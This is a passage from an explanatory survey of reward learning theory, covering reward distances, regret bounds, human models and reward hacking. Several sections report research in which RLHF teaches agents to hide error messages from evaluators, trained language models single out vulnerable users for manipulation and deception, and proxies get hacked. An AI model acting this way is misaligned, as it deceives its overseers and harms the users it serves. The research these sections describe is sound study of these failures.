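The distance, d, is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also proved a guarantee about regret. Write J₁ for the true expected total reward. Suppose training replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that the learned reward rates at least as highly. Then

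J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where U is a constant for the environment, and the bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies. If U × d is 0.1, for example, optimising the learned reward can never lose more than a tenth of that gap. They proved a matching lower bound too, so a large distance means that some such replacement really does cause a large loss. It follows that any other distance with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. Its own bound grows with the size of the numbers in the reward function, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same.

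In tests on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, in MDPs with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a continuous task with a simulated robot arm, STARC ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but it estimated a distance of about 0.9 for one that was equivalent to the original and should have scored 0. Skalse and colleagues attributed this to sampling noise that always increases the estimate. Their theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions.

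### Small error in training, large regret afterwards

STARC can certify a learned reward only by comparing it with the true reward, which isn't available for a quality like helpfulness. Developers do have an estimate of the reward model's average error on data like its training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (ICML 2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues asked whether a small average error guarantees low regret.

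Their setting favors the learner. The MDP is finite, and the reward model's expected error on the data distribution is known to be below some level ε, so there is no uncertainty from a small sample. They then consider the regret of a policy that is optimal for the worst reward function meeting this standard. For any data distribution that covers every state and action, a small enough ε guarantees low regret. But for any fixed ε, however small, some data distributions permit high regret, even among those that cover every state and action. A distribution permits it if some bad policy uses only states and actions that are rare in the data.

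Suppose, for example, that 99.9% of the answers in the training data are worth 5 and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 0.1% are worthless, but the reward model gives them 10. The average error in training is then only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. But a policy that maximises the learned reward will produce only the worthless answers. The average error on its output is 10, a thousand times higher than in training, and its regret is 5.

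The reassuring half of the theorem is of little use for language. If every answer has a probability of at least p in the data, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/p on any one answer. With 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷, so the average error would have to be extremely small for this bound to be useful.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the same gap for RLHF. They multiply the square root of the mean squared training error by a coverage coefficient, which grows as the policy moves away from the reward model's data. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, with a square root of 0.316. The coefficient for a policy that gives only the rare answers is √1,000, or 31.6. The product is 10, so here the bound is exact. (Their theorem scales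 rewards to between 0 and 1, but the arithmetic is the same.)

RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model helps. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β is the penalty's strength. If the original model supplied the training data in the example, it gives worthless answers 0.1% of the time. After optimisation, this rises to 1.2% with β = 2, 13% with β = 1 and 96% with β = 0.5.

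Fluri and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty strength is safe in general. If the original model has, for every prompt, some bad answer that it gives rarely enough, training with the penalty can lead to high regret even when the reward model's error is within the limit. This is because a policy that always gives an answer with original probability p receives a penalty of only β × ln(1/p), while a given average error allows the reward model to overrate that answer in proportion to 1/p. For a one-in-a-million answer, ln(1/p) is about 14, but an average error of 0.01 allows the reward model to overrate it by 10,000.

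This argument holds only if scores have no upper limit. If scores can differ by at most 10 and β is 1, the penalty prevents any answer from becoming more than about 22,000 times as likely, which keeps a one-in-a-million answer at or below 2.2%. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves a more optimistic result: under certain conditions, including a common bound on the possible rewards, the total regret of online RLHF stays finite however long it runs. Online RLHF keeps collecting preferences on the current model's answers, so raters soon see any overrated answer that becomes common.

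### What makes a reward model useful

Other research examines which reward model will improve a given language model fastest during training. Its results don't always support the idea that a reward closer to the true one is better.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be almost useless for training. If it scores a language model's likely answers at 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, the order may be right, but reinforcement learning gets very little signal from such small differences. The strength of the signal depends on the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the answers that the current language model tends to give. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.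 If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum rises tenfold.

Razin and colleagues used a large existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five others on its preferences and built a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order, which made it 100% accurate. All the rewards had the same overall scale. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters still improved much more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the Pythia model's own answers, and 0.94 for the two combined. These figures come from only six reward models, one of them built to prove the point, so the negative sign means little.

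Even training directly on the true reward was slower for the first couple of passes than training on one of the imperfect substitutes. With longer training, the gain in true reward levelled off sooner with a substitute than with the true reward, and could reverse. The best reward model also differed between language models, because reward variance depends on which answers a language model is likely to give, so a single ranking of reward models cannot hold for all of them.

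In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same Princeton group, went further and proved that some reward errors help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a much more common mediocre answer 0.8 and everything else −1. Training on the true rewards first pushes the model towards the mediocre answer, where it can stay for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this delay. They saw a similar effect with automatic checks, when an answer had to meet two constraints and the model already met one far more often. If each constraint earned half the reward, the model could learn to meet only the easier one, but it learned both when only answers that met both were rewarded.

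Shang and colleagues also proved that errors on answers the model rarely gives have almost no effect. Their result differs from that of Fluri and colleagues because Fluri and colleagues judge the policy at the end of a perfect optimisation, while Shang and colleagues follow gradual training for a limited time. The longer the training lasts, the rarer the answers must be for their theorem to hold, and the required rarity grows exponentially. Real training runs fall between the two cases. A bad answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 31 times in a single pass through InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, which may be enough for training to find it, while one with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ would never appear.

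### How much of the theory developers use

Reinforcement-learning researchers have continued to use the reward distances. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC as a training objective to match an agent's existing skills to a new task, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adapts reward distances to data that cover few of the possible transitions. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that include the true rewards.

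Developers of language models mostly judge reward models by ranking accuracy. Shang and colleagues cite EPIC, DARD and STARC, which measure the distance between reward functions, but object that all three ignore how training proceeds. They propose a version of ranking accuracy that discounts errors unlikely to do harm. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Neither distance measures nor ranking accuracy has yet produced a reliable way to test a reward model before a language model is trained on it.

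Developers have run into the gap between error and regret in practice. *R-Align* (2026) compares the results of training the same language model with two reward models of similar benchmark accuracy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but performance kept improving in one and collapsed in the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report from Nvidia on training reasoning models, calls the benchmark RewardBench a useful but imperfect guide and suggests that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking matters more. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on other models' answers but not on those of the model being trained, the failure that Fluri and colleagues' theorem describes.

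Developers have also independently come to use part of the method behind the reward distances. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and usually divides by the standard deviation. Much like STARC's first two steps, this removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt and then the scale, although the developers' purpose was to make training more stable and use less compute.

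## Models of the people who give feedback

The results so far assume a formula that connects people's choices to their wishes. Every reward-learning method needs such a link, called a human model, and a bad one can make the method infer the wrong wishes. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot leaves dirty cups in the sink. If the robot assumes that she always does what she wants, it will conclude that she likes dirty cups there, and it may add more.

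The usual human model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β r(c)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The earlier formulas set β to 1, which gives a 73% chance of picking the better of two options worth 2 and 1. If β is 0.1, the chance falls to 52%, and if β is 10, the person almost always picks the better one.

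Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula with much the same argument as the one for maximum-entropy IRL. Among all the patterns of choice whose average reward is within a set distance of the best, the formula gives the most random one. This makes it a sensible default for a designer who knows nothing else about the person, but it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

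### One formula for many kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues wanted to show that almost anything a person does to or near a robot can count as a choice of this kind. A push or a sentence has no reward of its own, so the designer has to specify which options the person had and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

| Evidence | Options the person had | What the chosen option stands for |
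|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have performed | That trajectory |
| Push on the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off-switch | Press it or leave it alone | Stay still from now on, or carry on as planned |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any trajectory that obeys it |
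| State of the room | Every state the room might be in | Any past behaviour that leads to that state |

Suppose the coffee robot is about to squeeze past the vase when its owner switches it off. Until then, the robot thought there was a 50% chance that she cares about the vase. Letting it carry on is worth 6 to her if she doesn't care and 1 on average, as before, if she does. Stopping it is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, the chance that she presses the switch is 0.25% if she doesn't care and 27% if she does, so the robot should now be 99% sure that she cares. With β = 0.1, it should be only 57% sure, because someone so erratic might press the switch for no reason.

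The options a person could have chosen matter as much as the choice itself. A robot could obey the instruction "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but the formula accounts for the fact that a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The robot usually has to guess which options the person had, and it may guess wrong. If the owner was in the shower while the robot passed the vase, she could not have pressed the switch, so her silence did not mean that she approved. The robot can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative evidence at the start, and comparisons were better for refining the reward later.

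### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various kinds of irrationality. They compared a learner that knew which kind it was dealing with to one that always assumed people were Boltzmann-rational. The wrong assumption impaired reward inference far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes even made the reward easier to infer. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't see a bigger one farther away. A learner that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby one is almost as good.

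No human model will ever be perfect, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error matters, and found that at worst it can ruin the inference. In a simplified version of their example, a person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a robot tries to infer which end she prefers. She sets it to 0.7, so the standard model infers that she prefers the high end. But suppose that people with an extreme preference for the low end are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to stop within a tiny range around 0.7. If the range is narrow enough, this odd habit barely affects the model's overall accuracy, yet it makes the one setting that the robot saw evidence of a preference for the low end. Hong and colleagues proved that an error like this exists for any task with continuous actions and any set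 of demonstrations. They also argued that it is contrived, because the odd habit has to coincide with exactly the actions that the robot observes.

They then found a condition, called strong log-concavity, that excludes such cases. As the reward function varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards throughout, so that it has a single peak. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. If this condition holds and the data fit only one reward function, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most a constant times the human model's average error.

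Hong and colleagues tested this on small grids and on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The ten people who played it tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the learner a range of human models, from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the real players, the better the learner inferred where the pad was. This was an easy case, though, because the learner only had to infer one number, the pad's position, and knew the rest of the reward. In a 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan called the standard model of people "completely wrong", though sometimes useful, and said log-concavity was probably not true of people either, "but almost".

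Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford reached more pessimistic conclusions in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where they worked out exactly which errors each human model tolerates when data are unlimited. If the learner only needs to find the best policies, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who tries every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong β. The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no error, and none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

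This analysis treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so even a tiny difference counted as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, repeated it with the STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1, and reached the same conclusion. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance they describe as very large.

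Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner discounts by a factor of 0.99 per step, while she really uses 0.98. The robot can give the kitchen a potential of 1,000, which adds 990 points for entering, subtracts 1,000 for leaving and subtracts 10 for each step spent inside. Under the robot's assumption, these changes don't affect her behaviour. But at her real discount factor, the bonus for entering would have to be 980 to have no effect. The difference is an extra 10 points for every step that ends in the kitchen, as much as the designer awards for a delivered coffee, and a larger potential would make it larger.

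Both groups agree that a small error in the human model can have terrible effects in the worst case. They disagree about more ordinary errors, most sharply about discounting. Hong and colleagues proved that the harm from a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the error. Their proof relies on the assumption that only one reward function fits the data, which rules out the kitchen bonus. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false for most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues measure the plain distance between parameters, the kind of comparison that EPIC and STARC were designed to replace.

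The optimistic bound is also very loose for patient people. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, Hong and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of 400 on the human model's error. A model that picked among the four actions at random would have an error of at most 1.39.

The pessimistic theorems also have a weakness, because they allow for every reward function that a learner might return. A learner that preferred small or simple rewards would not return one with a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their results, provided that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. A rough human model is probably good enough when little about the reward is unknown, as in Lunar Lander, but neither group gives much reason to rely on one when the reward could be almost anything.

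Raters' discounting of the future and mistakes about physics matter little when they compare two finished answers to one prompt. But raters may not see everything the system did, they may want different things from one another, and the system may change what they want.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A user who gives ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages ChatGPT read to write it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on the expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats this evaluator as fully informed, so it learns to reward what looks good to the evaluator.

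In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it also hides the error message. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean a hidden failure, or that the agent stopped after the driver, which carries no penalty. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely scores such a log as a loss of 3 points, less than the 5 for a visible failure, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. In general, if the extra penalty for hiding a failure is r points, the agent learns to hide failures whenever the evaluator thinks the probability that such a log hides one is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here.

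A more suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure counts that log as a loss of 5.4. The agent then gets a better rating by attempting the installation and letting the evaluator see it fail.

Lang and colleagues define both faults by comparison with the policy that has the highest true reward. Deceptive inflation means the agent looks better than that policy would and the evaluator overestimates its results by more. Overjustification means the evaluator underestimates the agent's results by less, but the agent gets less true reward. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending an hour-long meeting on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues proved that the policy RLHF produces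 must have at least one of these faults if there is no randomness in what the evaluator sees and the policy that looks best is not the one that is best. The same argument applies to direct preference optimization.

The obvious remedy is to include the evaluator's limited view in the human model. In small simulations with an artificial evaluator, this produced the best policy in three of the four cases where standard RLHF had failed, although Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to determine the reward, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Where the choices do contain enough information, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the learned reward, which is more encouraging than the results on discounting.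 But the method requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs about every sequence of events that could have produced a log, and nobody has that information for a real software agent.

### Raters who want different things

RLHF usually pools the choices of many raters and fits one reward model to them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood.

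Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, with mostly well-off users. Suppose reading about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, is worth −1 point to each well-off user, because it tries their patience, and 20 points to each poorer one. If 80% are well off, the information is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points on average. But it loses 80% of its comparisons, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to leave it out. They proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, because a comparison shows which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

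They also proved that the usual Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by a voting rule, the Borda count, if raters compare every pair equally often. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and all of them against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward although most raters like A best. The majority could make A win by falsely ranking C above B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Raters who care about the outcome therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

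Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number, with a wide spread where raters disagree. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and the other half record which is less harmful. The reward model's input doesn't show which half a comparison comes from. They measured how often each reward model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

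| Reward model, from Siththaranjan and colleagues | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, both, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, both, judged by the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

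The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The distribution alone did not help. The figures are for reward models, not chatbots trained with them, but they suggest that some jailbreaks work because developers have combined two aims in one score.

### Preferences that the system can change

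In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that a person has one fixed reward function. In their version of an MDP, the person has a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change the person's state.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who at first rates a conspiracy video at −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates later ones at +100. A recommender that maximises Bob's ratings as they come in will show him the videos if it plans over at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

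Using only Bob's initial preferences avoids the problem if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him the videos even after he would otherwise have lost interest. A therapy chatbot trained on a new patient's preferences could reinforce unhealthy habits of thought in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found faults in all of them. Some encourage influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that in many settings the best policy is to do nothing. The mathematics may not contain the information needed to choose between the objectives. The numbers could be the same if the videos were piano lessons that Bob hated at first and later loved, but many people would approve of that influence.

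In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, similar to the thumbs-up that real users give, to test whether the models would learn to exploit this kind of incentive. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

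Targeting only vulnerable users makes the manipulation hard to detect. A test on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones. The users in the experiment were simulated, so it can't show how many real people would fall for the manipulation, but it does show that training on user feedback can reward a model for finding vulnerable users.

### Comparing decisions instead of outcomes

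The theories above mostly assume that people compare total rewards. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret, meaning how far each clip of behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose the owner watches two clips of the coffee robot, one where it takes two steps towards the kitchen and one where it takes two steps away. The robot loses 1 point per step, so both clips have a total of −2, and the standard model predicts that she will choose at random. But the robot that walked away wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so that clip has a regret of 4, while the other has a regret of 0. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that she will prefer the clip where it walks towards the kitchen 98% of the time.

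Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described people's actual preferences better and led to better learned rewards. They also proved that an unlimited number of preferences generated by the regret model identifies the set of best policies, while preferences based on total reward may not in several common settings.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people do compare regret, an algorithm that assumes they compare totals learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. A step away from the kitchen would get −2 instead of −1, because the figure also counts the step back. That figure would be wrong if the owner moved the coffee machine to another room.

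The distinction disappears in ordinary RLHF. The regret of a complete answer is the best possible score minus the answer's score, and when a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the best possible score is the same for both and cancels out. The distinction could matter for software agents, though, if raters judge only part of a task. An agent that has spent ten minutes reading documentation has produced nothing yet, but reading first may have been the right decision.

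### Large models as models of people

In her 2023 talk, given as she took leave from Berkeley to join Google DeepMind, Dragan said that she had made only "a little bit of progress" in years of work on modelling people. She hoped that large models could help, since they may capture human behaviour better than any formula.

Language models could plausibly help with some of the problems above. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to learn people's biases from demonstrations, which ran into difficulty without prior knowledge. Language models have plenty of it from training text in which people describe how they procrastinate, misjudge risks and regret things. They might also supply the beliefs that Lang and colleagues' remedy needs, by predicting what an evaluator would conclude from a given log. Developers could check these predictions by asking evaluators, and small errors would often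 do little harm.

A model can predict what people do and still be wrong about what they want. Someone who buys chocolate every day may love it, or may be trying to give it up and failing, and both explanations predict the same purchases. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate a person's reward function from their mistakes. A language model could also consider what the buyer says about chocolate, but it would then have to choose whether to rely on the words or the purchases, and developers would have no independent record of the buyer's wishes to check that choice against.

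Better prediction would not help with Bob, because a designer who could forecast both of his possible futures perfectly would still have to decide which Bob to please. It could also make matters worse, since a system that predicts people's behavior well can manipulate them more effectively. Williams and Carroll's models could already pick out the vulnerable 2% of their simulated users.

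## Reward hacking and the return of reinforcement learning

A reward learned from people will be wrong somewhere because no model of people is perfect, and designers who write rewards by hand make mistakes too. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. They call the reward the boat was trained to maximise a proxy, because it stood in for the true reward.

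### Almost every proxy is hackable

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is the expected total of the proxy and J₂ that of the true reward. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never do harm, whatever route the training takes.

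Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic (worth 1 to the owner) than for cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2). A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because a combination with a higher proxy reward is never worse for the owner than one with a lower proxy reward.

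That holds only when the robot's choices are certain. If the robot cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and does nothing else, it earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 from the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, so it is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is nearly unavoidable. When all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. Restricting the policies to those that are close to the best for the proxy doesn't help. But a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, such as the robot's eight combinations of rooms.

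The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward function works like a slope across the space of these frequencies. If that space were a field, the true reward might rise by 1 with each step north, and the proxy by 1 with each step north or east. Two steps east and one step south would then raise the proxy by 1 and lower the true reward by 1. Whenever two reward functions slope in different directions, some move across the space raises one and lowers the other.

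Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". Under it, a dishwashing reward is hackable if some policy would wash no dishes but solve climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes will never find that policy. They also point out that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They advise using learned rewards only to find a policy in a controlled setting, and testing that policy before deploying it.

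### Goodhart's law and when to stop

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023; published at ICLR 2024), Karwowski, Bai, Skalse and colleagues studied how often this happens in MDPs and why. They mixed true rewards with random ones to make proxies of varying quality, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard in small grids, trees and random environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This percentage depends heavily on how they made the proxies. In an earlier study by Alexander Pan and colleagues, five of nine hand-built proxies led to reward hacking.

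The true reward turns because the field has a fence, which represents the fact that no policy can be in every state all the time. Training starts in the middle and follows the proxy north-east, so both rewards rise until it hits a stretch of fence that runs two steps east for every step south. The only way to raise the proxy further is to follow the fence south-east, and the true reward falls all the way. If the proxy's slope had pointed closer to north, the policy would have gone the other way along the fence and the true reward would have kept rising. A small change in the proxy can therefore make a large difference to where training ends.

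Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this picture. If the designer knows that the angle between the two slopes is at most θ, training should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's steepest slope. In the field, θ is 45° and the steepest slope is √2, or about 1.41, so the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit on the way to the fence but only 0.45 along it, so training stops at the fence. The rule prevented every such fall in their experiments.

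However, the rule stops training when any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if most would keep rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The designer also has to know the angle, which is a form of the STARC distance between reward functions, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low. Estimating the angle usually requires some access to the true reward, such as expert judgement.

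### Hacking relative to a base policy

If almost every proxy is hackable, the label doesn't help anyone choose between proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes rewards nobody would have chosen, such as the exact negative of the true one. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did, so the base policy's true reward is the threshold for how bad a result must be to count as hacking.

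In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But when the cars optimise average speed, they block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely.

The definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same training run. Suppose the true reward rises from 5 to 8, then falls to 6 while the proxy keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues would record a drop of 2, and under the 2022 definition that drop proves that the proxy is hackable. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, because the final reward of 6 is still higher than the initial 5.

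Their definition leads to a guarantee. With both gains over the base policy measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If the new policy drops half of the base policy's visits and makes the other half twice as often, χ² is 1. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is then at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy during training.

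RLHF's KL penalty differs from the χ² penalty in two ways. First, it grows only with the logarithm of how much more common an answer has become. If a policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives one time in a million, χ² is about a million and KL is tiny by comparison. Second, the usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, not the states those actions lead to. In a simulation of diabetes patients, for example, the proxy includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

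| Median true reward, from Laidlaw and colleagues | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
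| RLHF for a chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The tomato grid comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The penalty on visited states made the largest practical difference in the glucose task, where a penalty on actions was no better than keeping the base policy unchanged. All these figures use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer without access to the true reward would have to guess.

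For RLHF, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimising the proxy without a penalty led to very low true reward, and either a KL or a χ² penalty prevented this. The χ² penalty did better than KL by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between the KL runs, although the χ² runs were more consistent. The paper's main idea, penalising visited states rather than actions, couldn't help here, because a chatbot that gives one answer and stops never reaches later states, which makes the two approaches equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected state and action penalties to have different effects once developers trained agents over many turns.

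In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that many theorems cannot distinguish a mediocre result from a disaster because they compare a policy with the best possible one. Their definition compares a policy with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than this baseline, but not by much. To measure how much worse, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, as if all the benefits of past human effort had been lost.

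### The argument that reward would matter again

By early 2025, people were asking Joar Skalse, who was finishing a doctorate at Oxford, why anyone still worked on reinforcement learning when language models had made it look outdated. He replied that February with roughly the following argument.

1. Developers can give a system a goal by training it on examples, by prompting it or by having it maximise a reward.
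2. Examples and prompts tie the system to what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players may become slightly better than any of them by combining their best play, but it won't invent strategies that none of them knows.
3. Maximising a reward, usually with some form of search, has no such limit.
4. Language models have mostly automated things that people can already do, so for them reward has been optional. People will eventually want systems that go further.
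5. Somebody will then have to give a system a reward function and let it optimise in a large, open-ended domain. They will need to know whether the method that produced the reward function is reliable, which is what the theory studies.

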